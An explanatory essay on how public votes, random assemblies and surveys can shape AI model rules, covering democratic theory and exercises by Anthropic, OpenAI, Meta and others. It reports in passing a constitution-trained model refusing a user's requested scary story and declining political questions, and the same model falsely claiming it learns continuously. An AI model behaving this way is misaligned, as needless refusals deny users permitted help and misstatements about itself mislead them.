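Suppose a government office uses a chatbot to handle disability benefit claims, and holds an open vote on how the chatbot should behave. The 500 participants are mostly welfare advisers, students and software developers. Claimants have the most to lose, but some have no internet access at home, read little English, or are too ill or busy to take part.

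*Volunteers supply ideas and reasons.* An adviser might point out that the chatbot ends a session after two minutes without typing, which penalises people who type slowly. The office can check this and fix it even if only one person noticed. The make-up of the group matters little here, because the quality of a reason doesn't depend on how many people hold it.

An engaged minority can still miss concerns that other people have. A claimant who shares a phone with an abusive partner might want the chatbot to leave no record of a conversation, and none of the 500 may have thought of this. According to the encyclopedia, the political scientist Jane Mansbridge thinks disadvantaged groups particularly need representatives from their own ranks when their interests are not yet fully articulated. Many interests in AI are not yet fully articulated, because people are still finding out how chatbots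 affect them. The office can use the reasons it receives, but it can't conclude that they are the only ones.

*Volunteers include the people most affected.* Castiglione and Warren (2013) propose in *A New Ecology of Democratic Representation?* that everyone a decision might affect should have an equal opportunity to influence it. This is a good reason to give claimants more say than students. But an open vote attracts affected people who are able to take part, so the few claimants among the 500 probably have better health, better English and more free time than other claimants. A chatbot that suits them might not suit the others. If the office wants to rely on this argument, it has to find the missing claimants, for example by telephoning some with an interpreter.

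*Volunteers care more.* A head count ignores how much each person stands to gain or lose. Suppose a rule that ends idle sessions shortens the queue, saving 80 claimants a minute each, but makes the 20 slowest typists lose half an hour each. If everyone voted in their own interest, the rule would win by 80 to 20, even though it would save 80 minutes and waste 600. If the slow typists were more likely to vote, the result would better reflect what is at stake.

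Turnout depends on effort as well as concern. A claimant may care a great deal but not vote because it would mean a bus ride to the library, while a student with a mild opinion can vote from home. Some people also care intensely about things that barely affect them. The office can measure stakes more directly by asking participants how much a rule would affect them.

Nobody forbade the claimants to take part in the office's vote, but those who never saw the link had no real opportunity to do so, let alone an equal one, so their silence can't count as consent. Elections also bind people who stay at home, but before an election, the authorities tell everyone when it is and what it will decide, and they provide a way to vote without a computer.

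### The case against

James Fishkin, the political scientist who developed *deliberative polling*, makes the best-known case against treating open votes as public opinion. In *Strategies of Public Consultation*, Fishkin (2006) calls them SLOPs, or "self-selected listener opinion polls", a term from the days of radio phone-ins. He warns that self-selection makes the result unrepresentative and, separately, that an organised group can capture the vote.

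His example of capture is *Time* magazine's poll to name the person of the century. Turks organised to vote for Kemal Atatürk, the founder of modern Turkey, by post, fax and internet. Atatürk finished far ahead in every category, including greatest thinker and greatest entertainer. His supporters were sincere, and the result showed how proud they were of him, but it didn't show what people around the world thought.

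Fishkin is almost as critical of ordinary opinion polls. Since one person's opinion rarely changes a policy, most people have little reason to study it, and many will give an opinion they don't have. When researchers asked Americans about the "Public Affairs Act of 1975", many took a position on it, although no such law existed. A poll of a random sample could just as easily produce firm-looking percentages on an AI rule that few respondents had ever considered.

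The engaged minority have shown an interest in the subject, but they haven't necessarily thought carefully about it. Participants on Polis typically vote every eight or nine seconds, and an enthusiast may have heard only one side. Fishkin therefore separates who takes part from whether they have weighed the arguments. Volunteers who spend hours discussing balanced materials may reach thoughtful conclusions, but these still aren't the conclusions of the whole public. Deliberative polling combines a random sample with briefing materials, small-group discussion and questions to competing experts.

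In *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?*, the philosopher Cristina Lafont (2017) objects to giving even this kind of group the power to decide. Such groups are attractive because random selection makes them a *mirror* of the public and discussion acts as a *filter* that improves their opinions. Lafont argues that once discussion has changed the members' opinions, the group no longer mirrors the public.

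Suppose 60% of the public want chatbots to refuse medical questions, and so do 60% of a randomly selected group. After a weekend of discussion, only 35% of the group still do. Their new opinion may be wiser, but most of the public don't share it, so the group can no longer base its authority on thinking as the public does. It could instead base its authority on being better informed, but Lafont asks why we shouldn't then appoint experts, who know even more.

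Lafont argues that even if most of the public would have changed their minds after hearing the same arguments as the group, this may not be true of each person. Some members of the group heard all the arguments and still wanted chatbots to refuse. Someone at home who holds that view can't tell which side she would have ended up on. If the disagreement is about values, she also has no particular reason to trust a majority that doesn't share hers.

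Lafont's argument is convincing against anyone who calls the group's decision the public's own. It is a weaker reason to leave decisions about a chatbot's behaviour to the company's employees, who usually make them now, because she compares small groups with a citizenry that could decide for itself. She accepts that randomly selected groups resemble the public more closely than experts and political elites do. A company that followed such a group could reasonably say that it had consulted a fairer cross-section of the public than its own staff.

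Lafont also wants to keep such groups for other purposes. In the example, people who oppose the medical rule could publicise the group's change of mind and the reasons for it, to challenge the majority to think again. In *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, a later reply to critics, she still prefers uses that help citizens take part to uses that give small groups power. An open vote can contribute reasons to the same debate, but it can't show what typical people think after discussion.

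Lafont also warns that new opportunities to take part can leave powerless groups even further behind, because self-selection tends to favour the wealthy and educated. The French consultation in which manual workers made up 0.4% of respondents fits this pattern. People with money often have influence already. Mansbridge, in *Recursive Representation in the Representative System*, observes that the most active and affluent donors can have a continuing exchange with their representatives even in national politics. If the same kinds of people also dominate an open vote on AI, they gain another way to exert influence, though the vote appears to give everyone a say.

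### When self-appointed representatives are legitimate

Charities and campaigners regularly speak for people who never elected them. The political theorist Montanaro took a question from *The Economist*, "Who elected Oxfam?", as the starting point for a book on such self-appointed representatives. She concludes that they can represent people democratically but don't always do so.

Michael Saward's theory of representation helps to judge when an engaged minority can speak for others. Saward (2006), in *The Representative Claim*, treats representation as a claim that someone makes about a group and about their own fitness to speak for it. Members of the group can accept the claim or dispute it. Saward (2016), in *Fragments of equality in representative politics*, adds that the claim is democratically legitimate only if the people concerned accept it and can do so openly and without coercion.

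In the benefits example, a charity for blind people might tell the office that blind claimants want to reach a human within one minute. The office could ask some blind claimants whether they agree, whether they trust the charity to speak for them, and whether another organisation does it better. If they accept the charity's claim, it has a good case for speaking for them on this issue, even if its staff can all see. The office's willingness to listen doesn't strengthen that case, since the office isn't the group the charity claims to represent.

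Most of the 500 voters would fail this test because they only clicked on statements. They never made a claim that anyone could accept or reject, and claimants had no chance to respond. An adviser who writes "My clients need more time to reply" is making such a claim, and the office can check it with the clients.

Self-appointed representatives have some advantages over elected ones. Saward points out that they can take up a narrow or temporary grievance and speak for people in several countries. This suits AI, since a chatbot's users may live anywhere, while a member of parliament answers to one district. Similarly, in what Mansbridge calls *surrogate* representation, a legislator may speak for people in other districts who share a concern, even though they can't vote for or against that legislator. The encyclopedia also describes her *selection model*, in which people choose a representative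 who already wants what they want, so they have less need to monitor and punish that person. An open vote also relies on shared motives, but the people being represented don't choose the voters who speak for them.

Saward's test is weakest for people who can't easily take part in a vote, because they can't easily reject a false claim either. He acknowledges that education affects people's confidence, fluency and access to the media, and that some groups are so marginal that hardly anyone notices whether they object. He also cites research on a series of national bodies that Australian governments created to represent Aboriginal people. These bodies failed partly because they had too little connection to Aboriginal communities. A convener that appoints its own spokespeople for claimants could repeat this mistake.

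Mansbridge recommends *recursive* representation, in which representatives and the people they speak for listen to each other and revise their views over several rounds. The charity would report the office's answer to its members, hear their objections and return with a changed proposal. This takes time, but it lets people who missed the original vote influence what others say on their behalf.

### Whether non-participants would accept the result

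Participants tend to like these exercises. Those in Meta's 2023 forum on generative AI rated it at least 8 out of 10 on average in every participating country. But their approval doesn't show whether people who didn't take part would accept the group's decision, which a developer that wants legitimacy needs to know. A limited search found no experiment that tested this for AI rules.

A useful experiment would tell people about a decision on how a chatbot should behave, and randomly vary how the group that made it was chosen, whether its members had discussed the issue, and what they decided. The most informative answers would come from people who dislike the decision. Suppose 80% of those who like it accept it, whichever group made it. Among those who dislike it, 20% accept it from an open vote and 45% from a randomly selected group that heard both sides. Using the random group would then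 have raised their acceptance by 25 percentage points. If the two figures were the same, acceptance would depend only on whether people agreed with the decision, as we would expect from Lafont's argument.

### Combining a wide call with a chosen group

A convener can use an open call to collect ideas and a smaller, more balanced group to weigh them. The British think tank Demos is testing this in a €1 million project called Waves. Its first trial, in the London borough of Camden, is about adult social care rather than AI, but the design would work for either. Demos' *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop* describes four phases, the last of which had not yet begun:

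1. Over 1,200 residents said what would matter most if they or a loved one needed care.
2. Demos and its partners randomly selected 41 of those residents to reflect Camden's population. They discussed the issue in three online sessions.
3. Other residents give their views on the ideas from these discussions.
4. The smaller group is due to meet again to consider the responses and reach conclusions.

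Consulting the wider public again partly answers Lafont, because people outside the small group can object before it finishes. But the lottery drew the 41 from the 1,200 volunteers, so it couldn't include anyone who hadn't volunteered. Suppose half of the 1,200 had cared for a relative, compared with a tenth of all residents. A lottery that balanced only age, sex and ethnicity would still pick about 20 carers, while 41 typical residents would include about four. The extra carers might be welcome in a discussion of what good care involves, but not in an estimate of how much tax residents would pay for it. The convener could correct this particular imbalance by also setting a quota for carers.

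People selected for a discussion may still stay quiet. Parts of the discussion had no human facilitator, and software prompted people who hadn't spoken much. Between 83 and 93% of participants agreed that they had opportunities to share their views in these parts, but one reported that two others "hardly said a word" and seemed nervous. A convener that makes an effort to recruit people with little education or English could still miss their views if they don't speak in the discussion.

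Taiwan recruited its 2024 assembly by text message. Most adults have a phone, so a text can reach people who would never visit a consultation website. The organisers can also calculate a response rate, which they couldn't do with an open call. But people still choose whether to reply. If one in a hundred does, the organisers can select a group from the respondents that matches the population by age and region, but they learn nothing about the 99 who didn't reply.

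Meta has held much larger discussions with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab. The first, on bullying in virtual worlds, involved more than 6,300 people from 32 countries, according to Stanford CDDRL's *Navigating the Future of AI*. In the October 2023 forum on chatbots, 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States met online over a weekend in 166 small groups. They discussed 38 proposals, including ones about whether chatbots should be humanlike and whether users should be allowed to have romantic relationships with them.

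According to *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024), the organisers found these participants through the polling firm YouGov, which surveyed 16,344 members of its opt-in panels. About a third said they were interested. The organisers invited 3,974 of them, and 39% took part. At those rates, inviting everyone who was interested would have brought in only about 13% of those surveyed. People who work at weekends or look after children were probably less likely to take part.

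The report's claim that its results generalise to each country's population is too strong. It weights participants on traits such as age, sex and education, but weighting can't make people who spend a weekend discussing chatbots typical of those who won't. A control group of 1,108 answered the same surveys without joining the discussions, which helps to show what the discussions changed. But the control group had also expressed interest, so it can't show how interested people differ from everyone else. The nearly 11,000 panel members who weren't interested would be a better comparison for that.

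Participants became more positive about AI in all four countries.

| | Said AI has a positive impact, before | After | Had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 77.6% | 81.7% | 62.0% | 74.3% |
| Germany | 56.4% | 61.0% | 61.7% | 69.0% |
| Spain | 65.8% | 74.6% | 64.2% | 73.6% |
| United States | 49.8% | 54.4% | 59.5% | 71.3% |

The discussions made people more critical of chatbots in some ways, as well as more enthusiastic. In Spain and the United States, agreement that chatbots reproduce biases in their training data rose by more than 11 points. Agreement that chatbots will make people feel less lonely rose by 10.6 points in Spain but only 0.1 points in Brazil, so a result from one country may not hold in another.

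The rise in chatbot use illustrates Lafont's point about the filter. By the end, participants had more information and more experience of chatbots, which made them less like the people they were supposed to represent. Meta learned more about what informed people might want than about what its users currently want. It also chose the four countries and was free to ignore the results.

### Small groups with the power to decide

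*From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) proposes "consent assemblies", small groups of randomly selected people who would decide on a population's behalf whether companies may use its data, for instance to train AI models, and on what conditions. Kyi and colleagues argue that individual consent often fails because people can't study every request and because one person's data can reveal things about others. A model's constitution raises a similar problem, since a developer can't negotiate a separate constitution with each person the model affects. The proposal is a design for future research, so nobody yet knows whether people outside an assembly would regard its consent as theirs.

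In June 2026, Frazier proposed a citizens' council of 100 randomly selected Americans that would choose three constitutions for AI models. Some federal contracts would require one of the three. Members of the public could submit a constitution if they collected 100,000 electronic signatures. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would check the submissions for missing parts and serious risks, and test how models trained on them behave. Later councils could keep, amend or replace the chosen constitutions.

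This sensibly combines self-selected proposers with randomly selected deciders. But AI companies could submit constitutions without collecting any signatures, while everyone else would need 100,000, which are hard to get without money or an organisation. People who lack time, English or internet access would be unlikely to propose anything, and would depend on the lottery picking someone like them.

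One hundred people is also a small group for such a large decision. Suppose the council chose between two constitutions by majority vote, and 55% of Americans would prefer constitution A after the same three-month briefing. Even with perfect random selection, a majority of the council would prefer constitution B about 13% of the time. The briefing could affect the outcome more than chance, since experts from government and industry would write the materials.

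Frazier expects few companies to give up the federal contracts, and thinks other large customers would come to prefer models that meet the same standard. The council could therefore affect many people who had no say in choosing or removing its members. If Congress created the council, voters would have at least some control, because they could elect people who would change or abolish it. A company could set up its own council with the same members and briefing, but voters would not have this control over it.

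An open vote can be good enough for one purpose and useless for another, so a convener should decide how the result will be used before recruiting anyone.

| Use | Who needs to take part | What the convener should watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Finding missing ideas | Anyone who wants to, plus people from groups that an open call tends to miss | The number of votes for an idea doesn't show how many people in the population support it |
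| Spotting objections | People the rule would affect, and organisations they accept as speaking for them | One good objection can be enough, but silence doesn't mean approval |
| Estimating support | A random sample of the population with a high response rate | A sample that has discussed the issue shows what informed people might think, not what the public thinks now |
| Setting binding rules | All citizens, their elected representatives, or a randomly selected group to which a law has given this power | The people the rules bind need to know the reasons and have a way to change the rules |

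## Turning votes into rules for a model

A vote produces a list of popular statements or answers. Before a developer can train a model on this list, someone has to decide which items to keep and how to word them. Two exercises turned public input into a trained model or a changed rulebook. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project trained a model on principles that Americans had voted on. In 2025, OpenAI used people's rankings of example answers to look for changes to its Model Spec. Both used recruited samples, so neither shows what an open vote would produce.

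### How 1,002 Americans voted on a constitution

Anthropic and its partner had a survey firm recruit 1,002 adults who, as a group, matched the US population on age, gender, income and region. The firm's tools didn't allow matching on race.

To pass a screening test, people also had to say that they had discussed generative AI or ChatGPT with friends or family in the past month and had read news about it in the past four months. Pilot runs without this filter had attracted more spam. The researchers assumed that the filter wouldn't bias the sample much, because 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023. But it probably excluded many of that 58% too, since someone can hear of ChatGPT without discussing it or reading about it. The participants were therefore closer to a cross-section of Americans who were following AI than of Americans in general.

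Participants voted on a modified version of Polis that let them add a statement only after voting on 30 statements, or on all of them if there were fewer than 30. This reduced repetition and nonsense. Participants cast 38,252 votes and wrote 1,127 statements.

Some of the published figures are inconsistent. Anthropic gives an average of 34 votes per person, but the total works out to 38 per person, and 34 is the average per statement. Polis sorted the participants into opinion groups of 708 and 386, a total of 1,094, which is 92 more people than took part. The software may have counted some returning participants twice. These errors are too small to change the main findings.

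The researchers wrote 21 seed statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution. In pilots without seeds, participants had often been confused about what to write. The researchers thought the seeds probably had little effect on the result, since only the first few voters were more likely to see them. Yet at least nine of the 21 are recognisable in the final constitution, including five of the seven inspired by Anthropic's. One of these five favours the reply that "least endorses torture, slavery, or cruelty". Participants did approve these statements, but some of the similarity between the public's constitution and Anthropic's came from the seeds.

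### From 1,127 statements to 75 principles

The researchers removed about three-quarters of the statements participants wrote, leaving 275. In Gelauff's collection of Polis conversations, conveners rejected about 45% of statements. The researchers used criteria they had set beforehand to remove duplicates, nonsense, offensive or irrelevant statements, and statements too badly phrased to understand. They reworded statements instead where they could. For example, "Never sexually harass" became "The AI should never sexually harass users."

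The researchers counted a statement as irrelevant if rewriting the constitution couldn't produce the behaviour it described. They removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because the chatbot had no means of reporting anything. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) covers models that can send emails, so anyone running such a vote today would have to let people vote on that idea.

The researchers chose among the 275 statements using group-aware consensus, a score that multiplies together the rates of agreement in each opinion group. The median score was 0.70, and they kept statements that scored at least 0.723. With two groups, a statement equally popular in both needed about 85% agreement in each to be kept.

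The 85% agreement cutoff came from matching the number of ideas in Anthropic's existing constitution, not from a decision about how much agreement was enough. Two researchers counted 95 separate ideas in that constitution, and the team then took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95 ideas. Similar lengths made the two documents easier to compare and training more likely to succeed. If Anthropic's constitution had contained only 60 ideas, the public's would have been shorter too, and the cutoff would have been higher.

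Chance also affected which statements were included. If the votes were spread evenly over the 275 statements, each got about 139, roughly 90 from the larger group and 49 from the smaller one. A score at the cut-off would then have a margin of error of about ±0.1. The median score was only 0.02 below the cut-off, so a different 1,002 people could have moved many statements across it.

Anthropic gives two examples of statements that failed because the groups disagreed. One put the common good above individual rights, and the other put individual liberty above collective welfare. The researchers had written both as seed statements.

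Another seed statement would have stopped the AI from acting as if it were giving official medical, legal or other professional advice. Nothing like it appears in the public's constitution, so it presumably fell below the cut-off. Anthropic's own constitution had separate principles against giving medical, legal and financial advice, so a developer that followed the vote would have had noticeably different rules on this subject.

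Three researchers then merged statements that repeated each other, so that an idea wouldn't gain weight just because many people had submitted it. Some repetition remained, as about ten of the final 75 principles concern truth or accuracy. The team also gave no extra weight to more popular principles, so being "least scary" counted as much as being "least dangerous or hateful".

The last step was to rewrite each statement as an instruction for training, in which a model compares two replies and picks the one that better fits a principle. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." The researchers changed as few words as they could, but the meaning still shifted slightly. Two rude replies would both fail the original standard, but a model following the instruction would still pick the less rude one.

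An instruction can also apply in cases voters didn't intend. When the researchers asked the finished model for a very scary story about death, it declined, apparently because of the principle about being least scary. A model trained on Anthropic's own constitution wrote the story. People who don't want a scary AI are probably thinking of how it treats them, and few would object to a ghost story someone asked for.

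Some of the principles conflict. One favours replies that go along with the conversation "without filter", while others favour the least toxic reply or rule out advice on breaking the law. Anthropic left the model to resolve such conflicts and acknowledged that these choices need much more human care.

### What the public's constitution changed

To measure the effect of the new constitution, Anthropic trained one model on it and another on the company's existing constitution. It kept everything else the same, including the data, the number of training steps and the random seed. This is a strong design, because any difference between the models must come from the constitutions. But Anthropic trained only one model on each constitution, so the experiment can't show whether the smaller differences would appear again.

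The public constitution and Anthropic's shared about half of their ideas. The public constitution put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. It also tended to describe good behaviour, whereas Anthropic's tended to list things to avoid.

The models were about equally capable.

| Test | Public's constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Language and knowledge questions (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
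| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, as rated by people | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness, as rated by people | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

The last two rows are Elo scores. A 22-point lead means raters would prefer the higher-scoring model in about 53% of comparisons.

The paper uses conflicting labels for the harmlessness scores. In a table they are "harmfulness" scores, which would make the public's model the safer one. In the text they are harmlessness scores, but the paper then concludes that people found Anthropic's model slightly more *helpful*. Harmlessness is the most likely reading, since the raters were choosing the reply they preferred. The difference between the models is barely statistically significant under either reading.

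The public's model showed less bias on all nine traits covered by a test of social bias. The test's questions leave out the information needed to answer them, to see whether the model falls back on stereotypes. The difference was comparatively large for disability, which the public's constitution mentions specifically. However, a model can also do well on such questions by being more reluctant to guess, and the public's model declined to answer political questions more often. Some of the improvement may therefore come from general caution.

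On political questions, the public's model's answers were two to three percentage points less representative of Americans' opinions, for every group from very conservative to very liberal. Anthropic attributes this to the refusals. Training a model on Americans' principles doesn't necessarily make it sound more like Americans, because people who want an impartial chatbot aren't asking for one that shares their opinions.

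The researchers also wrote questions to bring out differences between the models. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained that the landing was real, while the other said it had no view. When asked whether it could learn new things, the public's model replied "Absolutely!" and said that it learned continuously. The other model correctly said that its answers depended on its original training. The public had approved a principle favouring replies that show learning from mistakes, which seems to have led the model to mislead people about itself, despite all the principles about truth.

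None of these tests measured how often the model followed its constitution. *SpecEval* (2025) later tested this on 16 models from six developers. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 84% on Claude's constitution. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 averaged 79%, with lower scores on some important rules, including the one against political manipulation. OpenAI published its own set of tests in March 2026 and found that its newer models complied better, though a small part of the improvement came from judging older models by more recent rules. Even if a developer adopts a rule exactly as the public wrote it, the developer's models will sometimes break that rule.

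### OpenAI compares people's rankings with its rules

OpenAI asked people to judge answers instead of rules. It recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. They had to read English but could write in their own language. Each person reviewed between 5 and 20 invented requests to a chatbot, on subjects where people could reasonably disagree about the best answer. For each request, they ranked four answers and explained their ranking.

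Participants didn't read the Model Spec, so OpenAI tested whether they agreed with it by having a model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers according to the Spec. On average, people agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

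The 80% may overstate how much people agree with the document itself. The ranking model had already learned from data about human preferences, so it might have agreed with participants fairly often whatever was in the Model Spec. OpenAI acknowledges this influence and could measure it by having the model rank the answers again without the document. If agreement fell only to 78%, little of it would be due to the Model Spec.

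The ranking also depends on how a model interprets vague rules. OpenAI gives the example of a rule that its models should generally fulfil requests "from any point on the opinion spectrum". Given this rule, one model might rank a one-sided essay first when a user asks for one, while another might still prefer an essay that mentions the other side.

OpenAI then tried two methods of turning the disagreements into proposed changes. In the first, which was automated, a model looked for patterns, suggested new wording, and kept the suggestions that made the ranking model agree more closely with the participants. In the second, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked whether participants' explanations supported them.

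The researcher noticed, and the automated method missed, that participants would want a chatbot to pick up on indirect hints of suicide. But a researcher can't read everything if many more people take part. The automated method handles large numbers better, though it can favour wording that happens to suit one ranking model, and a different model might apply the same words differently.

### What OpenAI adopted and what it refused

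One adopted change clarified an existing rule on political persuasion. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a vendor's summary of the study, gives the wording before and after. The old text allowed "general" persuasive political content unless it manipulated people by exploiting the characteristics of an individual or group. The new text allows content for a broad or unspecified audience, with the same exception, and adds that this applies to any politician, party or campaign. A user can therefore ask for a speech supporting a particular candidate.

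OpenAI turned down or postponed two more consequential requests. Many participants wanted the models to write more political content tailored to particular audiences. OpenAI refused because of the risk of individual targeting on a huge scale. Its policy, *Political campaigning restrictions*, still prohibits "individualized or segmented campaign messages" even if a person reviews each one before it goes out.

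Many participants also supported letting the models write erotica for consenting adults. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), OpenAI postponed this until it had done more research and product development. The company already agreed with the participants in principle, so the delay was about safeguards.

OpenAI was cautious because participants had judged each answer in isolation. Someone who sees one letter urging retired nurses to vote for a candidate may find it harmless but still object to software that sends a different letter to every voter in the country. This is a good reason not to treat the rankings as permission. But OpenAI could have explained the risk to participants and asked them again. If most had still wanted tailored messages, the company would have had to say openly that it was overruling them.

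Participants never saw the proposals, including the ones OpenAI adopted. OpenAI accepts that it may have misread what they meant. For example, someone might have ranked a campaign speech first because they liked its style, and would be surprised to learn that the ranking had counted towards a rule about political persuasion.

The researcher's point about suicide may also have influenced the rules OpenAI published two months later. Under those rules, models should respond supportively when the context strongly suggests a risk to someone's life, even if the person doesn't mention suicide. In one example, a user who has lost their job and can't pay the rent asks where to buy rope. The guidance closely resembles what the researcher inferred, but the resemblance alone doesn't show that the study caused the change.

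### Criteria written by participants

A ranking shows which answer someone prefers but not why. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) used another part of the same study to find the reasons. After ranking the answers to a request, participants rated six ready-made criteria for a good answer, each from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). They could also write and rate their own.

Language models then removed criteria that were unclear, contradictory or irrelevant, leaving about 15,000 for 986 requests. The full version of the data keeps all of these, including ones that conflict with each other. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, for example, avoiding religious commentary and adding "relevant Islamic context" both had positive ratings.

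The core version keeps up to four popular criteria per request that don't conflict. For the question about polygyny, it kept neither of these two. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the core version often reflects the dominant views among participants.

The full version gives an answer points for each criterion it meets, then divides the total by the highest score achievable:

points for a criterion = average rating × (number of people who rated it)^(1/4)

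The second factor gives slightly more weight to criteria that more people rated. If 16 people rate a criterion 5 on average, it is worth 5 × 2, or 10 points. Nobody else rated the criteria that a participant added, so if someone rates their own criterion 10, it is worth 10 × 1, the same as the one rated by 16 people. The core version uses the share of criteria that an answer meets.

Hitzig and colleagues tested the scores on new answers to 140 of the requests. They had 982 people compare the answers, including 297 who hadn't been in the original study. When two answers had different scores, people preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The scores predicted the crowd's overall order of the answers better, matching it for 75% of pairs with the full version and 76% with the core version.

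The crowd's preference is easier to predict than each person's because averaging removes individual disagreements. Suppose 60 out of 100 people prefer answer A to answer B. A method that predicts A will be wrong about 40 people but right about the crowd. Some errors on individual choices therefore come from differences of opinion, which no single score could predict.

The result for the crowd may slightly overstate how well the scores predict its preferences. Participants compared the crowd's original favourite with two rewrites, one of which a model had revised to meet more of the criteria. If people preferred that rewrite because it was clearer or more thorough, their choice would still have counted as a correct prediction. The other rewrite, which a model had improved without using the criteria, was a partial check on this. On the original answers, the scores matched the crowd's order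 for only 61% of pairs with the full version and 58% with the core version, even though participants had seen those answers before writing their criteria. Hitzig and colleagues caution that the two sets of answers are hard to compare.

The criteria are still useful because a developer can read them and argue about them. One request came from a parent who wanted help talking to a child about the family's "beliefs on being gay". Under the core criteria, the model should avoid expressing personal opinions and also affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. Many people would say these conflict, although the process was supposed to remove conflicts, and nobody would have noticed the problem from a ranking alone.

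OpenAI presents the scores mainly as a tool for research and for diagnosing its models' behaviour. It says the criteria represent the participants' views and not its own, so publishing them didn't commit the company to following them.

### Where staff made the decisions

Employees made important choices in both exercises, but at different stages.

| | Public constitution, 2023 | Model Spec study, 2025 |
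|---|---|---|
| What participants judged | Rules written by other participants and the researchers | Answers written by AI models |
| What participants could not consider | Statements the researchers had removed | Subjects OpenAI had not selected |
| How the winning ideas emerged | A formula, with a cut-off that depended on the length of Anthropic's constitution | A model or a researcher looked for patterns in the disagreements |
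| Who wrote the rules | Participants, with merging and rewording by researchers | OpenAI staff and a model |
| Who could reject a popular idea | Moderators, before the vote on it | Internal reviewers, after the study |
| What the result changed | A research model | The rules for OpenAI's products |

The public had more control over Anthropic's 2023 constitution than over OpenAI's rules. Once a statement had passed moderation, its score decided whether it went into training, and nobody at Anthropic could drop a popular principle for being inconvenient. Anthropic could accept this because it was training a research model that it didn't have to sell. OpenAI was changing the rules for products with hundreds of millions of users, and it kept the right to reject changes the public wanted.

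Outsiders can also check more of the decisions in the 2023 exercise. Anthropic published the votes and the code it used to build the constitution, so anyone can try a different cut-off and see which principles drop out. OpenAI published its participants' responses, which lets others look for patterns it missed. But outsiders can't repeat its internal review, where staff also considered safety policy and product changes already under way.

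Both exercises lacked a final check by the public. After drafting the rules, the convener could show them to some of the original participants and to new people, along with a few answers that each rule would produce. People could then reject any rule whose wording no longer matched what they meant. Such a check might have caught the principle about being "least scary" in 2023. OpenAI says that finding out what people really want would require asking them again about the proposed change and its effects.

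Participants would also need to say how firm a rule should be. OpenAI's rules have five levels of authority. Nobody outside the company can override the top two. App developers can override the third, users can override the fourth, and the model can set aside the fifth if the context suggests that the user would want it to. The rule on medical, legal and financial advice, which tells models to give information but leave definitive advice to professionals, is at the third level, so a company building an app for doctors could switch it off.

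If 80% of voters support such a rule, OpenAI still doesn't know whether those people would let a hospital switch it off. In the 2025 study, OpenAI said that public input was less likely to change higher-level rules, so participants had the most influence over the lowest-level rules, which are the easiest to override.

### How far public votes shape developers' rules now

Public votes have had a small direct effect on the rules for products that people use. Anthropic added at least one principle from its experiment, about respect for disability rights, and announced it when it released Claude 3 in March 2024. OpenAI clarified its rule on political content after the 2025 study. It had also consulted around 1,000 people in pilot studies that informed some of the changes in its February 2025 update, announced in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025).

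Staff still write and approve the documents. Anthropic chose the outsiders who reviewed its January 2026 constitution. The 81,000 Claude users it consulted may influence its thinking, but they didn't vote on principles for the constitution. The consultation also left out people who avoid chatbots.

At OpenAI, employees from several departments approve the final text. The company's March 2026 account lists public feedback as one of four regular sources of changes, along with problems that staff find, changes in company policy, and new products or abilities. OpenAI says public feedback has led to many changes since 2024, but it counts comments on feedback forms and published criticism as well as organised studies. It doesn't report how many changes came from each source. OpenAI says it is investing in more exercises like the 2025 study, but it doesn't promise to adopt what participants want.

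Google DeepMind's November 2026 experiment tested a method of using AI agents to speak for people. Its participants divided up a research budget rather than writing rules for a model. Future of Life Institute's *Behavior Specification Transparency* (2025) found no detailed public document setting out such rules for the company's Gemini models, or for models from Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba, though some of these companies may have published one since. A developer without such a document can still ask people what they want, but outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the answers changed anything.
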